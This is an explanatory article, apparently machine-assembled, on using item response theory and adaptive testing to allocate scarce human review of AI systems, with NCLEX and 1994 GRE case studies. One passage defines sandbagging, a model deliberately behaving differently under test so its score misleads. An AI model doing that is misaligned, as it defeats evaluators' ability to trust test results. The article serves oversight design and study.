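# Adaptive testing methods for allocating scarce human attention in AI oversight

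## What an oversight query is and how adaptive tests choose questions

An adaptive test is an exam in which the answers so far determine the next question. Exam designers developed the idea because fixed exams waste examinees' and examiners' time on questions so easy or so hard for a particular examinee that the answers reveal little. Adaptive tests use a statistical theory called item response theory to estimate how much a given examinee's answer to each question would reveal about them, so that a computer can choose the most informative question next.

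People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem. They can review only a small share of what the systems do, so someone has to choose which cases they see. Whether the exam designers' methods help with that choice depends a good deal on what the reviewer needs to find out.

An oversight query is one request for human judgment about an AI system, for example to grade an answer, pick the better of two answers, or approve or block an action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, reports that researchers generally regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system. It adds that much of the research is either purely conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 domains and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and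 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The supply of human attention does not grow with the number of agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet that runs around the clock, so the supervisor has to choose which agents to scrutinize. Attention also declines with use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a thought experiment with two guards for a coding agent, where a guard is a program that decides which of the agent's actions go to a person. One guard escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred. The second produces the worse outcome because its routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous action needs. The paper's results come from modelling rather than from trials with people, but tired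 reviewers who approve everything are a familiar problem.

A system's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much human attention it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability. Reviewers can also miss defects in work they check. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of ones that would have exposed the fault.

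### Four purposes of a query

When the aim is to measure a trait of an AI system, such as how strictly it refuses harmful requests, the AI model is the examinee and each prompt is an item. A person or an automatic judge (a program that scores outputs cheaply but with some error) marks each response. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety of language models this way, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, applies the scheme to attacks on a model. An attack is an easy item if most models resist it and a hard item if only the most robust models do.

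The roles reverse when the goal is to learn what people want. When a developer shows someone two answers and asks which is better, the unknown is the person's preference, so the human reviewer is the examinee and the pair of answers is the item. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* covers schedules for paired comparisons in the same chapter as adaptive testing. In a model arena, however, people vote between answers in order to rank models. The same choice is then evidence about the models, and the voter is closer to a measuring instrument than to an examinee.

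An organisation may instead want to know how often outputs are bad, for example what share of last month's answers contained a serious error. The target is then a proportion across a whole population of outputs, rather than a trait of an individual examinee. If an automatic judge has already scored every output, the human labels in effect test the judge. People label a small sample, and the organisation uses the gap between their verdicts and the judge's to correct the overall figure. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies a version of this problem with many tasks and a fixed budget for human validation, where nobody knows in advance on which tasks the AI is unreliable.

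Other queries are meant to catch a particular bad output before it does harm. The standard case is an approval gate, which pauses a coding agent's risky action until a person allows or rejects it. The examinee is that one action, and the reviewer sees it once. A good estimate of the agent's general trustworthiness helps in deciding what to escalate, but it will not by itself prevent a specific harmful action, such as deleting the wrong database.

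One judgment can do several of these jobs, but the best choice of cases differs between them, so people need to settle the purpose of a review before choosing its cases. A reviewer who sees only the outputs that look most dangerous should catch more bad ones than a reviewer who sees a random sample of the same size, but the failure rate among those dangerous-looking outputs will be far higher than the system's overall rate.

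### Item response theory

If two students each answer 14 of 20 questions correctly but one had harder questions, their equal scores don't indicate equal ability. Item response theory accounts for this by placing examinees and questions on the same scale. An examinee's position, θ (theta), represents a latent trait such as mathematical ability or a language model's strictness about refusals, which can't be observed directly. A question's position, b, is its difficulty. Zero on the scale is usually the average examinee, and one unit is usually one standard deviation.

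The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It makes the chance of passing depend only on the distance between examinee and item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In this theory, an item's difficulty b is the ability θ at which an examinee has a one-half chance of passing. An examinee whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes with probability 0.73, and one two units above passes with probability 0.88.

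The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak examinees equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For an item of difficulty 0 with a = 1.5, the chance of passing rises from 0.18 for an examinee at θ = −1 to 0.82 for one at θ = 1. With a = 0.8, it rises only from 0.31 to 0.69, so a pass or a fail is weaker evidence about the examinee's θ. The Rasch model gives the same estimate of θ to two examinees who pass the same number of items from the same set, whereas the two-parameter model gives more weight to passes on items with a higher a.

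For multiple-choice questions, a three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak examinee guesses right. *Elements of Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010) uses this model as its general case.

The choice of model is partly empirical. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the Rasch assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight, because discriminations within each benchmark varied by roughly a factor of ten. The guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and there by only one of their two criteria, and they chose the two-parameter model.

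The scorer estimates θ from the examinee's answers. For any candidate value of θ, the model gives the probability of each answer the examinee gave. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole pattern of answers, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this pattern most probable.

These methods rest on assumptions that oversight can easily break. One trait has to account for the answers, but eight safety benchmarks turned out to need three. Answers also have to be independent once θ is fixed, so that the chance of passing two items is the product of the separate chances. Ten rewordings of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) violate this, because a model that complies with the first will probably comply with the rest, so the ten answers provide closer to one answer's worth of information. An item's difficulty and discrimination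 also have to stay the same across examinees and over time. Test designers commonly treat the estimated values as if they were the true ones, as van der Linden and Glas note, so the reported precision doesn't reflect calibration errors. If the statistical model fits badly enough, an elaborate selection rule can do worse than a simple random sample.

### How much one answer is worth

Two things decide how far an answer narrows the estimate of θ: how fast the chance of passing changes as θ changes, and how noisy a single pass or fail is. In the two-parameter model the slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a pass-or-fail answer is P(1 − P). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

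I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The term P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the examinee has an even chance of passing, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. Information also grows with the square of discrimination. If discriminations in a benchmark differ by a factor of ten, the most discriminating item can therefore give a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating one for an examinee at the right level, which is why selecting items looks attractive.

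The independence assumption lets the examiner add up information across items. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is then

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

Here are three items for an examinee at θ = 0:

| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance of passing | Information | Such items needed for a standard error below 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 18 |
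| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 97 |

Eighteen items of the best kind give total information of about 10.1 and a standard error of about 0.31. The same precision takes more than three times as many blunt items, or more than five times as many sharp ones that are far too hard. Sharpness can make up for some poor aim, since an item with a = 1.5 stays more informative than a perfectly aimed item with a = 0.8 until it is about 1.65 units off target. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the total information, so halving it would take 72 of the best items in total.

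### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats this arithmetic after every answer. It needs a bank of calibrated items, meaning items whose difficulty and discrimination the designers have already estimated from earlier examinees' answers. A bank for one trait might hold 200 or more items (Weiss, 2011, *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*).

The program also needs a starting estimate. If it has no information about the examinee, it can assume the average, θ = 0. If it has earlier scores, it can use them to start closer to the examinee's true ability. Some programs start at a random point in the middle range so that not everyone gets the same first question. Van der Linden and Glas consider a bad starting estimate an acute problem only in short tests of about ten items, since tests of more than 20 to 30 items generally leave time to recover. It could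 therefore be a problem in oversight, where the whole budget may be ten queries.

The program then computes the information of every unused item at the current estimate and presents the item with the highest value. (Some other selection criteria account for the estimate being imprecise early on.) Suppose the best item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, and the examinee answers it correctly.

After a single pass, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is infinite, because a pass becomes more probable the higher θ is. The usual remedy is to combine the answer with a prior, an assumption about how the trait varies across examinees, typically a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With that prior, the estimate moves from 0 to about 0.49, and its standard error falls from 1 to roughly 0.82. Among equally sharp items, the most informative now has a difficulty near 0.5. If the examinee fails an item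 with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the estimate drops to about 0.13 and the standard error to 0.69.

The test continues until it meets a stopping rule, for instance when the standard error reaches a target or the examinee has answered a maximum number of items. A licensing exam only has to sort people into pass and fail, so it can stop as soon as the estimate is clearly above or below the pass mark.

Weiss prints the record of a real run with a target standard error of 0.20 and a cap of 40 items. The early estimates vary widely, from 2.77 after the fourth item to 0.36 after the eighth, and then settle. The standard error is 0.56 after ten items and 0.31 after twenty. The next twenty items reduce it by 0.09, to 0.22, so the test ends at the cap with the standard error slightly above the target.

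Adaptive testing is older than computers. In Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, a psychologist asked questions graded by age, moving down until the child got everything right at some level and up until the child got nothing right. In David Weiss's worked example, the child answers 60 questions from a bank of 210. *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Swanson, 1993) attributes the phrase "tailored testing" to Turnbull in 1951. The theory came mostly from Frederic Lord at Educational Testing Service, the American exam organisation. His *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing* (1968) compared simple rules for choosing items and scoring the answers. In the same year, Allan Birnbaum showed that, if guessing is impossible, the ideal next item has the highest available discrimination and a difficulty equal to the examinee's ability. Weiss developed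 computerized versions at the University of Minnesota from the early 1970s. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite his 1984 article with G. G. Kingsbury, *Application of Computerized Adaptive Testing to Educational Problems*, among their references for the method.

Adaptive testing can make human exams much shorter. Lord (1975), in *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability*, found a 25-item tailored test at least as good as a comparable 50-item conventional one. The examinees were simulated and presumably answered just as the model assumes, so this was about the most favourable trial the method could have had. But tests with real people have also become much shorter. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that adaptive testing usually cuts test length by half or more. They describe a psychiatric questionnaire of over 600 questions for which an average of 30 adaptively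 chosen ones gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with the full version and reduced the time taken from 115 minutes to 22.

These studies mostly compare an adaptive test with a fixed exam or the entire bank, which limits their relevance to oversight. Someone with a limited number of human queries could also draw cases at random, which takes much less work because it needs no calibration and no model of the examinee.

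### What an oversight setting has to supply

The adaptive testing loop requires an examinee that stays the same long enough to answer a series of items. An AI model with fixed weights meets this requirement and a person with settled preferences roughly does, but a single proposed action does not.

Adaptive testing also needs calibration data, and AI has few examinees to supply it. Weiss and Şahin doubt that adaptive testing is feasible with fewer than about 300 examinees if the item bank needs constant renewal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models, a large number for the field, and the plain fit was unstable. They split the models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and checked them on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors that pull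 extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%. Adaptive selection is especially exposed to this problem because it favours items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are high by luck.

A person or a computer has to score each answer before the program can choose the next item. Exam boards use questions that a computer can mark immediately. In AI testing, an automatic judge can score the answers, but then the adaptive test saves computing time and hardly any human attention. It saves much human attention only when people do the scoring, and then the program has to wait for them after every item.

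The bank must contain items near the examinee's level, and safety tests often lack them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), by Spagliardi and colleagues, lists ways that safety tests differ from ability tests, including strong ceiling effects and a mix of different kinds of harm in place of a single competence. The formula shows that an item a model passes 99 times in 100 carries about a twenty-fifth of the information it would carry if the model passed it half the time. No selection rule can help much when the bank is full of such items, and the failures that overseers care about most are usually rare.

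Items have to keep their properties, which they lose if examinees memorise them or a developer trains a model on them. The examinee also has to behave on the test as it does elsewhere. If a model is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately changes its behaviour under test to make the score misleading, the test can produce a precise estimate that doesn't reflect how the model behaves elsewhere.

Finally, choosing queries by Fisher information is reasonable when the goal is to place a model on a scale, but it can select the wrong queries at an approval gate. The formula treats the first query of the day and the five-hundredth as equally demanding of the reviewer, and it doesn't account for how much harm a missed failure would do. Reviewing an action that is 99% certain to be harmless would reveal almost nothing about the agent's θ, but a person should probably still see it if there is a 1%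 chance that it loses a company's customer records.

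## How the US nursing licence exam decides when to stop asking

A new nurse in the United States has to pass the National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX). The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the exam, reports that almost 400,000 candidates took it in 2025 (NCSBN, 2026). The exam has been adaptive since April 1994. It is designed to place each candidate above or below a pass mark, so it is a useful model for one kind of AI oversight. An organisation deciding whether to clear an AI system for a class of tasks also needs a yes or a no more than a precise score.

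### Choosing questions and stopping

NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) describes how the exam works. The trait θ is the candidate's entry-level nursing ability. Before each question, the program finds the content area that needs another question to keep the exam in line with its published plan. Drug treatments, for instance, make up 13 to 19% of the registered nurses' exam. Within that area, the program picks a question that the candidate should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly. For Rasch items, this is the question with the most Fisher information. The program never repeats a question from one of the candidate's earlier attempts.

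Candidates answer between 85 and 150 questions in at most five hours. The test-preparation company ATI (2026) notes that 15 of these are unscored, which leaves 70 to 135 scored questions. The unscored questions are new, and NCSBN is still measuring their difficulty.

Once a candidate has answered the minimum number of questions, the exam ends as soon as the estimate of their ability is above or below the pass mark with 95% confidence. In the exam's first two adaptive years, the program multiplied the estimate's standard error by 1.65 and stopped if the pass mark was further than that from the estimate, according to *Repeater Patterns on NCLEX using CAT versus NCLEX using Paper-and-Pencil Testing* (Gorham and Bontempo, 1996).

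The pass mark for registered nurses is now 0 logits, a logit being the unit of the Rasch scale. A Rasch item whose difficulty exactly matches the candidate's ability gives 0.25 units of information, so 70 such items give a standard error of 0.24. Under the 1.65 rule, the exam could then stop for anyone whose estimate is at least 0.39 logits from the pass mark. After 135 such items, nearly twice as many, that margin is 0.28 logits, a little more than a quarter smaller.

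If a candidate's interval still includes the passing mark at the maximum number of items, the program drops the 95% rule and passes the candidate if the final estimate is at or above the mark. NCSBN's *NCLEX Exam* (2013), a video made when the maximum was 250 items, shows such a case. The final estimate also decides the result for candidates who run out of time after reaching the minimum number of items. Anyone who runs out of time before that fails.

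In 2025, 54.8% of the 328,401 registered-nurse candidates stopped at the minimum number of questions, 23.1% went to the maximum, and the average was 105. The confidence rule might have let many of those who stopped at the minimum finish sooner. Exam length also depends on the mix of candidates. In 2024, when 73.3% passed, compared with 69.1% in 2025, more candidates finished at the minimum and fewer reached the maximum. Candidates near the passing standard need more questions, and nobody knows in advance who they are.

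### What the exam gains over random questions

NCSBN's figures allow a rough comparison with random sampling. In 2025 it tried out 2,502 new questions for registered nurses on an average of 905 candidates each. The questions had a mean difficulty of −0.69 logits, with a standard deviation of 1.30. If the Rasch model holds and the difficulties follow a bell curve, a question drawn at random from a similar bank would provide an average of about 0.18 units of information about a candidate at the pass mark. A question whose difficulty exactly matched the candidate's ability would provide 0.25. A test using random questions would therefore need about 40% more questions than one using perfectly matched questions to reach the same precision.

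That gain is modest, and it is an upper limit because it assumes perfectly targeted questions. Stopping early saves about as much, since the average candidate answers 105 questions instead of the 150 in a fixed exam of the maximum length. Someone without calibrated items could still save questions by stopping early, because a stopping rule also works on randomly drawn cases.

Gorham and Bontempo compared real candidates who had failed and tried again, 43,847 on the old paper exam and 19,119 on the adaptive one. On the second attempt, 52.9% passed on paper and 52.8% on the adaptive test. On the third, 36.9% and 39.3% passed. Ability estimates were much less stable on the adaptive test, with an average correlation between attempts of 0.415, compared with 0.685 for the paper exam. Gorham and Bontempo attributed this to the adaptive test's larger standard errors. These results fit what one would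 expect of a test that stops once the decision is clear, which is that it would be about as good as the paper exam for deciding pass or fail but worse for measuring ability. However, similar pass rates don't prove that the same people would have passed both versions.

### Other ways to pick the next item

The NCLEX matches each question's difficulty to its current estimate of the candidate's ability. This is sensible for a long exam, but the estimate can be badly wrong after two or three answers, and there are other ways to choose questions.

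Take a hypothetical exam with a pass mark of 1 and a candidate about whom nothing is known yet, so that the estimate is 0 and the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The program can ask a blunt question of average difficulty (a = 0.9, b = 0) or a sharp, hard one (a = 2, b = 1.5). Here is what each criterion makes of them:

| Criterion | Blunt question | Sharp question |
|---|---|---|
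| Fisher information at the current estimate | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Fisher information at the pass mark | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Kullback-Leibler information, averaged over θ = −2 and θ = 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Expected reduction in posterior variance | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Expected reduction in posterior entropy | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Only the criterion of maximum Fisher information at the current estimate selects the blunt question. This criterion minimises the standard error, assuming the estimate is about right. If the candidate's true θ is 2, the blunt question gives 0.10 units of information, while the sharp one would give 0.79. The formula has no term for doubt about the estimate, so it treats an estimate based on one answer the same as one based on a hundred.

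A program that uses Fisher information at the pass mark picks the questions that best separate candidates just above the mark from those just below. It doesn't need an estimate of the candidate's ability, so a poor start doesn't affect which questions it picks. Huebner (2012), in *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection*, describes this as common practice in tests that only sort people into categories. But it measures people far from the mark imprecisely, and it gives everyone the same top-ranked questions, which then leak.

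Kullback-Leibler information measures how well an item tells two particular trait levels apart, however far apart they are. If the chance of passing is P₀ at θ₀ and P₁ at θ₁, it is

K = P₀ ln(P₀/P₁) + (1 − P₀) ln[(1 − P₀)/(1 − P₁)]

K is the average evidence that one answer gives for θ₀ over θ₁ when θ₀ is true. To choose an item, a program averages K over a range of values around the current estimate and narrows the range as answers come in. The sharp question scores well because it's good at telling an average candidate from a very strong one (1.08 against 0.36), even though it's poor at telling an average candidate from a very weak one (0.14 against 0.36). Fisher information is the limiting case for two levels very close together, so the two criteria agree late in a test. The method's weakness is that the designer has to pick the range. If it is too narrow, the early protection disappears,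 and if it is too wide, the program wastes questions on possibilities that the answers have already ruled out.

The Bayesian criteria start from the posterior, the distribution of θ that results from combining the prior with the answers so far. For each item, the program works out the posterior after a right answer and after a wrong one, weights the two by how likely they are, and picks the item that should leave the least uncertainty. Variance depends on how far apart the plausible values of θ are, so doubt about whether a candidate is at −2 or 2 counts far more than doubt about whether they are at 0 or 0.5. Entropy depends only on how thinly the probability is spread, whatever the distance between values. Both criteria account for how little is known about a candidate early in the test, but they depend on the prior. If designers base the prior on typical candidates, an unusual candidate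 will get badly chosen questions until the answers outweigh it. Neither criterion uses the pass mark, so the program may keep choosing questions to settle whether a candidate who is clearly passing is at 1.5 or 2.5. When there are many unknowns, as when people compare pairs of answers, the variance becomes a matrix, and there is more than one way to shrink it.

None of these criteria protects against items whose estimated discrimination is high by chance. The choice between them probably matters little for the NCLEX, which has at least 70 scored items, and more for a reviewer who can grade only ten cases.

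### Wald's test

When the program checks a confidence rule after every answer, each check is another chance for an unlucky streak to end the exam, so the overall risk of error can exceed the 5% that applies to any single check. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this by using stopping bounds that account for the repeated checks.

The designer picks two trait levels, one just below the pass mark and one just above. A wrong decision about a candidate between them would not be serious, and Huebner calls this gap the indifference region. After each answer, the program divides the probability of all the answers so far at the upper level by their probability at the lower level, and takes the logarithm. The exam continues while that number stays between two bounds. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the bounds are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94.

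Suppose the two levels are θ = −0.5 and θ = 0.5, and every question is a Rasch item with its difficulty exactly at the pass mark of 0. A candidate at the upper level passes each question with probability 0.622, and one at the lower level with probability 0.378. A pass therefore adds ln(0.622/0.378) = 0.5 to the log ratio, and a fail subtracts 0.5. Five more passes than fails give 2.5, which is below the stopping threshold, but six give 3.0, which is above it. The test therefore stops when the numbers of passes and fails differ by six, and the candidate passes the exam if there are more passes and fails it if there are more fails.

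The number of questions this takes depends on the candidate:

| True θ | Average number of questions | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 95% |
| 1 | 13 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8 | over 99.9% |

A fixed-length test with the same 5% risks at ±0.5 would need about 43 questions for every candidate. Wald's test needs fewer on average, even for a candidate exactly at the pass mark. An individual run can be much longer, though, so real exams cap the number of questions.

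For a strong candidate, questions at the pass mark and questions at the candidate's own level work about equally well. At θ = 2, questions of difficulty 0 and difficulty 2 each add 0.38 to the log ratio on average, while a question of difficulty 1 adds 0.46. So the NCLEX loses little by matching questions to the candidate's level, and it avoids giving everyone the same questions.

The 5% error limit also applies only to candidates at or beyond the edges of the indifference region. In Huebner's first simulation, which used Wald's test with a bank of 500 items, the program classified only 88 to 89% of examinees correctly after an average of 47 to 48 questions. Many of those it misclassified were presumably close to the pass mark, where almost any test does badly.

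### Clearing an AI system

Suppose a company wants to let an AI system process supplier invoices without review. The system is the examinee, each invoice is an item, and a person grades each result. If the company had invoices whose difficulty exactly matched its chosen standard, it could use the six-more rule unchanged. For a system half a logit above the standard, the person would then need to grade only 22 invoices on average to reach a decision.

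The invoices are harder to get than the graders, because a company has only a handful of AI systems to calibrate them on, while NCSBN can try each new question on hundreds of nurses. The company also has to choose the passing standard, a judgment that no statistical rule can replace. NCSBN's board revisits the NCLEX pass mark every three years, with advice from an expert panel and surveys of educators and employers.

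A very short test may also cover too little. Six successes in a row would clear the system, even if all six invoices came from the same supplier. The NCLEX avoids this with its content plan and minimum length, and a company could do the same by requiring some trials from each type of invoice before the test can stop.

Repeated attempts also make a wrong clearance more likely. A rule that wrongly clears a bad system 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of clearing it at least once in ten independent attempts. Developers can resubmit a lightly changed model as often as the company lets them, so the company should either limit attempts or demand stronger evidence on later ones.

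The largest problem is that "passes half the time at the standard" is not what most people want from an AI system they no longer check. They want failures to be rare, and it takes many trials to show that. Suppose the company draws n past cases at random, a person checks each one, and all are correct. If the true failure rate were 1%, a clean run of that length would have a probability of 0.99ⁿ. To put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05:

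n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

So the company needs 299 clean checks. For a limit of 0.1% it needs 2,995, and for 0.01% almost 30,000. If one of the 299 checks finds a failure, they no longer support the claim. A company that planned from the start to tolerate one failure would need 473 checks. If it instead plans for 299 and extends to 473 only after finding one failure, it will clear a system with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time, because of the same repeated-checks problem.

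These numbers hold only if the reviewer notices every failure. A reviewer who misses half of them would need 598 clean checks for the same 1% limit.

Wald's test can still require many checks. Suppose it compares an acceptable failure rate of 1% with an unacceptable rate of 5%, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. A system with no failures then passes after 72 checks, and each failure adds about 39 more. Passing rules out a 5% failure rate, but not a rate slightly above 1%. Separating 0.1% from 1% takes 326 checks, even for a system with no failures.

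A model that links hard tasks to easy ones could get round the limit. Under the Rasch model, a system that passes half the tasks at some difficulty will fail 1% of the tasks that are 4.6 logits easier. About 45 graded trials on the hard tasks would give a standard error of 0.30 logits, which puts the failure rate on the easy tasks between roughly 0.6% and 1.8%. This takes far less grading than hundreds of random checks, but it assumes the curve holds for tasks much easier than any the company has graded. If the system also makes careless slips on 1% of tasks, whatever their difficulty, its real failure rate on the easy tasks is about 2%, but its pass rate on the hard tasks falls only from 50% to 49.5%, a change that 45 trials have almost no chance of detecting.

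## How the computerized GRE was memorized in 1994

None of the selection rules described so far accounts for who has already seen a question. This matters when examinees can talk to one another, as Educational Testing Service (ETS) learned from its adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the admission test for many American graduate schools. In December 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan gave ETS a list of exam questions that Kaplan's employees had memorized.

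ETS launched the adaptive GRE in November 1993. It was about half as long as the paper version, and students could take it on almost any day of the year. The paper exam was given four times a year with new questions each time, so remembered questions were of little use to later students. The adaptive exam reused the same questions for months, and ETS relied on the program to vary the questions between students.

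### The breach and the lawsuit

The fullest account comes from J. Frederick Motz (1997), the judge in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, and three colleagues took the exam in August 1994, mostly to get a feel for the format. His colleagues' reports made him doubt that ETS had enough questions. Three more employees took it in October and November and remembered many of the same questions. Kaplan's president, Jonathan Grayer, then asked for test-takers in other parts of the country, and fifteen more employees took the exam within a few weeks. Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions from what people remembered.

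Kaplan told ETS that 20 employees had collected 70 to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Motz counted 22 employees, but the four who went in August saw an older set of questions, so the collection probably came from 18 people. If the percentage is right, the exam drew on only about 250 to 290 questions.

Test designers call the set of questions in use at one time a pool. ETS used one pool from November 1993 through September 1994, and a second from October until Kaplan came forward. Yet in May 1994 it assured a New York State Senate committee that the GRE used "many pools of questions simultaneously". If ETS had rotated ten pools at random, Kaplan's eighteen people would have seen each pool less than twice on average.

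ETS suspended the computerized exam for the last week of December, then offered it for only two or three weeks a month until August 1995. It also rotated its question pools, developed new ones faster, and sued Kaplan, mainly for copyright infringement. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence of compromised results, and that coaching firms had "a special motivation to wish that computer-based testing would go away". Kaplan replied that it had shown the questions only to ETS and that the flaw existed whether or not anyone investigated it.

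Motz wrote that Kaplan would have done nothing wrong if it had only told ETS about the problem. But Kaplan had run a publicity campaign, and some of its statements to the press appeared to be untrue, such as the claim that there had been no organized plan. He thought a court could reasonably find that Kaplan had set out to discredit a type of exam for which its own courses weren't ready. He left the copyright claim for trial and dismissed the others. Kaplan settled in January 1998, paying $150,000 and promising not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* adds that Kaplan said it never had evidence of any student cheating.

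Kaplan was right about the flaw, whatever its motives. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized exams, quotes Cole's later admission that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. Two ETS test developers had warned of this a year before the launch. ETS also knew of possible remedies, because Stocking (1993) had examined two of them for the company in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*.

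Some arithmetic shows why so few people were enough. A question's exposure rate, r, is the share of examinees who see it. Suppose every question in a pool has the same exposure rate and each member of a group remembers half the questions they see. A group of k people then recalls a share 1 − (1 − r/2)ᵏ of the pool:

| Exposure rate | 5 people | 18 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 37% | 72% |
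| 20% | 41% | 85% | 99% |
| 70% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

High-stakes exams commonly cap each question's exposure at 20% of test takers, according to *S2A3* (2026), a paper on exposure control. Such a cap would make it harder for a student to learn questions from two or three friends, but eighteen organized people could still recover most of the pool.

### Why a few questions get most of the use

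Always choosing the most informative question makes some questions appear far more often than others. Suppose one question in a bank has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and every other question has discrimination 1. The first question gives 1.0 units of information to an examinee at its own level, while the others give at most 0.25. It remains the best choice for anyone whose ability estimate is within 1.32 units of zero, which covers 81% of a bell-curve population.

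Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002) simulated a law school admission test in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* and found 38 questions and reading passages that were shown, on average, to 70% of examinees. A typical examinee would therefore have seen about 27 of them. Meanwhile, most questions in real adaptive exams go almost unused, which wastes the money exam boards spent writing them.

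The average exposure rate is the length of the test divided by the size of the bank, so no selection rule can change it. On a 50-question test with a 753-question bank, each question goes to an average of 6.6% of examinees. Exposure control can only spread exposure more evenly across the questions, and it makes scores somewhat less precise because examinees sometimes get less informative questions.

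### Four ways to spread the use

The simplest remedy is to choose at random among the five or ten most informative questions, as Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, so that similar examinees no longer get the same sequence. However, *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* warns that the method may not keep the highest exposure rate at or below a target. A question that isn't chosen stays in the bank, and one that remains among the best five for ten draws has an 89% chance of being chosen at least once. *Computerized adaptive testing: implementation issues* (2010) reports a small simulation with 171 questions and 100 examinees, in which choosing among the best ten reduced the standard deviation of question use only from 17.7 to 14.8. The loss of precision depends on how informative the other questions are compared with the best one. If the average pick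 has 90% of the best question's information, the standard error rises by about 5%.

Sympson and Hetter's method, from 1985, gives each popular question its own lottery. If the program selects a question for 80% of examinees and the ceiling is 20%, the examinee should actually get it on a quarter of those selections:

P(shown) = P(selected) × P(shown, if selected) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

When a question loses its lottery, the program removes it for that examinee and tries the next best one. The designer has to find the lottery odds by simulation before the exam opens, and one round isn't enough. In this example, the first question now loses its lottery for 60% of examinees. If the second-best question was already the choice for another 15% and is next in line for all of that 60%, the program will select it for 75% of examinees, so it needs its own lottery. The designer repeats the simulation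 until the exposure rates settle, and has to start again whenever the bank changes.

A third approach saves the most discriminating questions for the end of the test. Chang and Ying proposed it in 1999, arguing that these questions are partly wasted while the ability estimate is still poor. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea (2006) describe the steps in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*. The designer sorts the question bank by discrimination and divides it into layers, for example five layers of 50 questions. The examinee answers six questions from the least discriminating layer, then six from the next, and so on. Within each layer, the program picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate and ignores discrimination.

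This works badly if sharp questions also tend to be hard, because the last layer then has few questions for average examinees. The solution is to group questions by difficulty first, then put one from each group into every layer. In Barrada and colleagues' simulations of banks with this problem, the change reduced their measure of uneven use by 74% and the typical error in θ from 0.302 to 0.291.

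Using layers seems to reduce precision only slightly. In simulated tests of variable length, *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (2025) found a typical error of 0.204 with maximum information and 0.210 with layers. If the tests were of equal length, the layered test would need about 6% more questions to close that gap.

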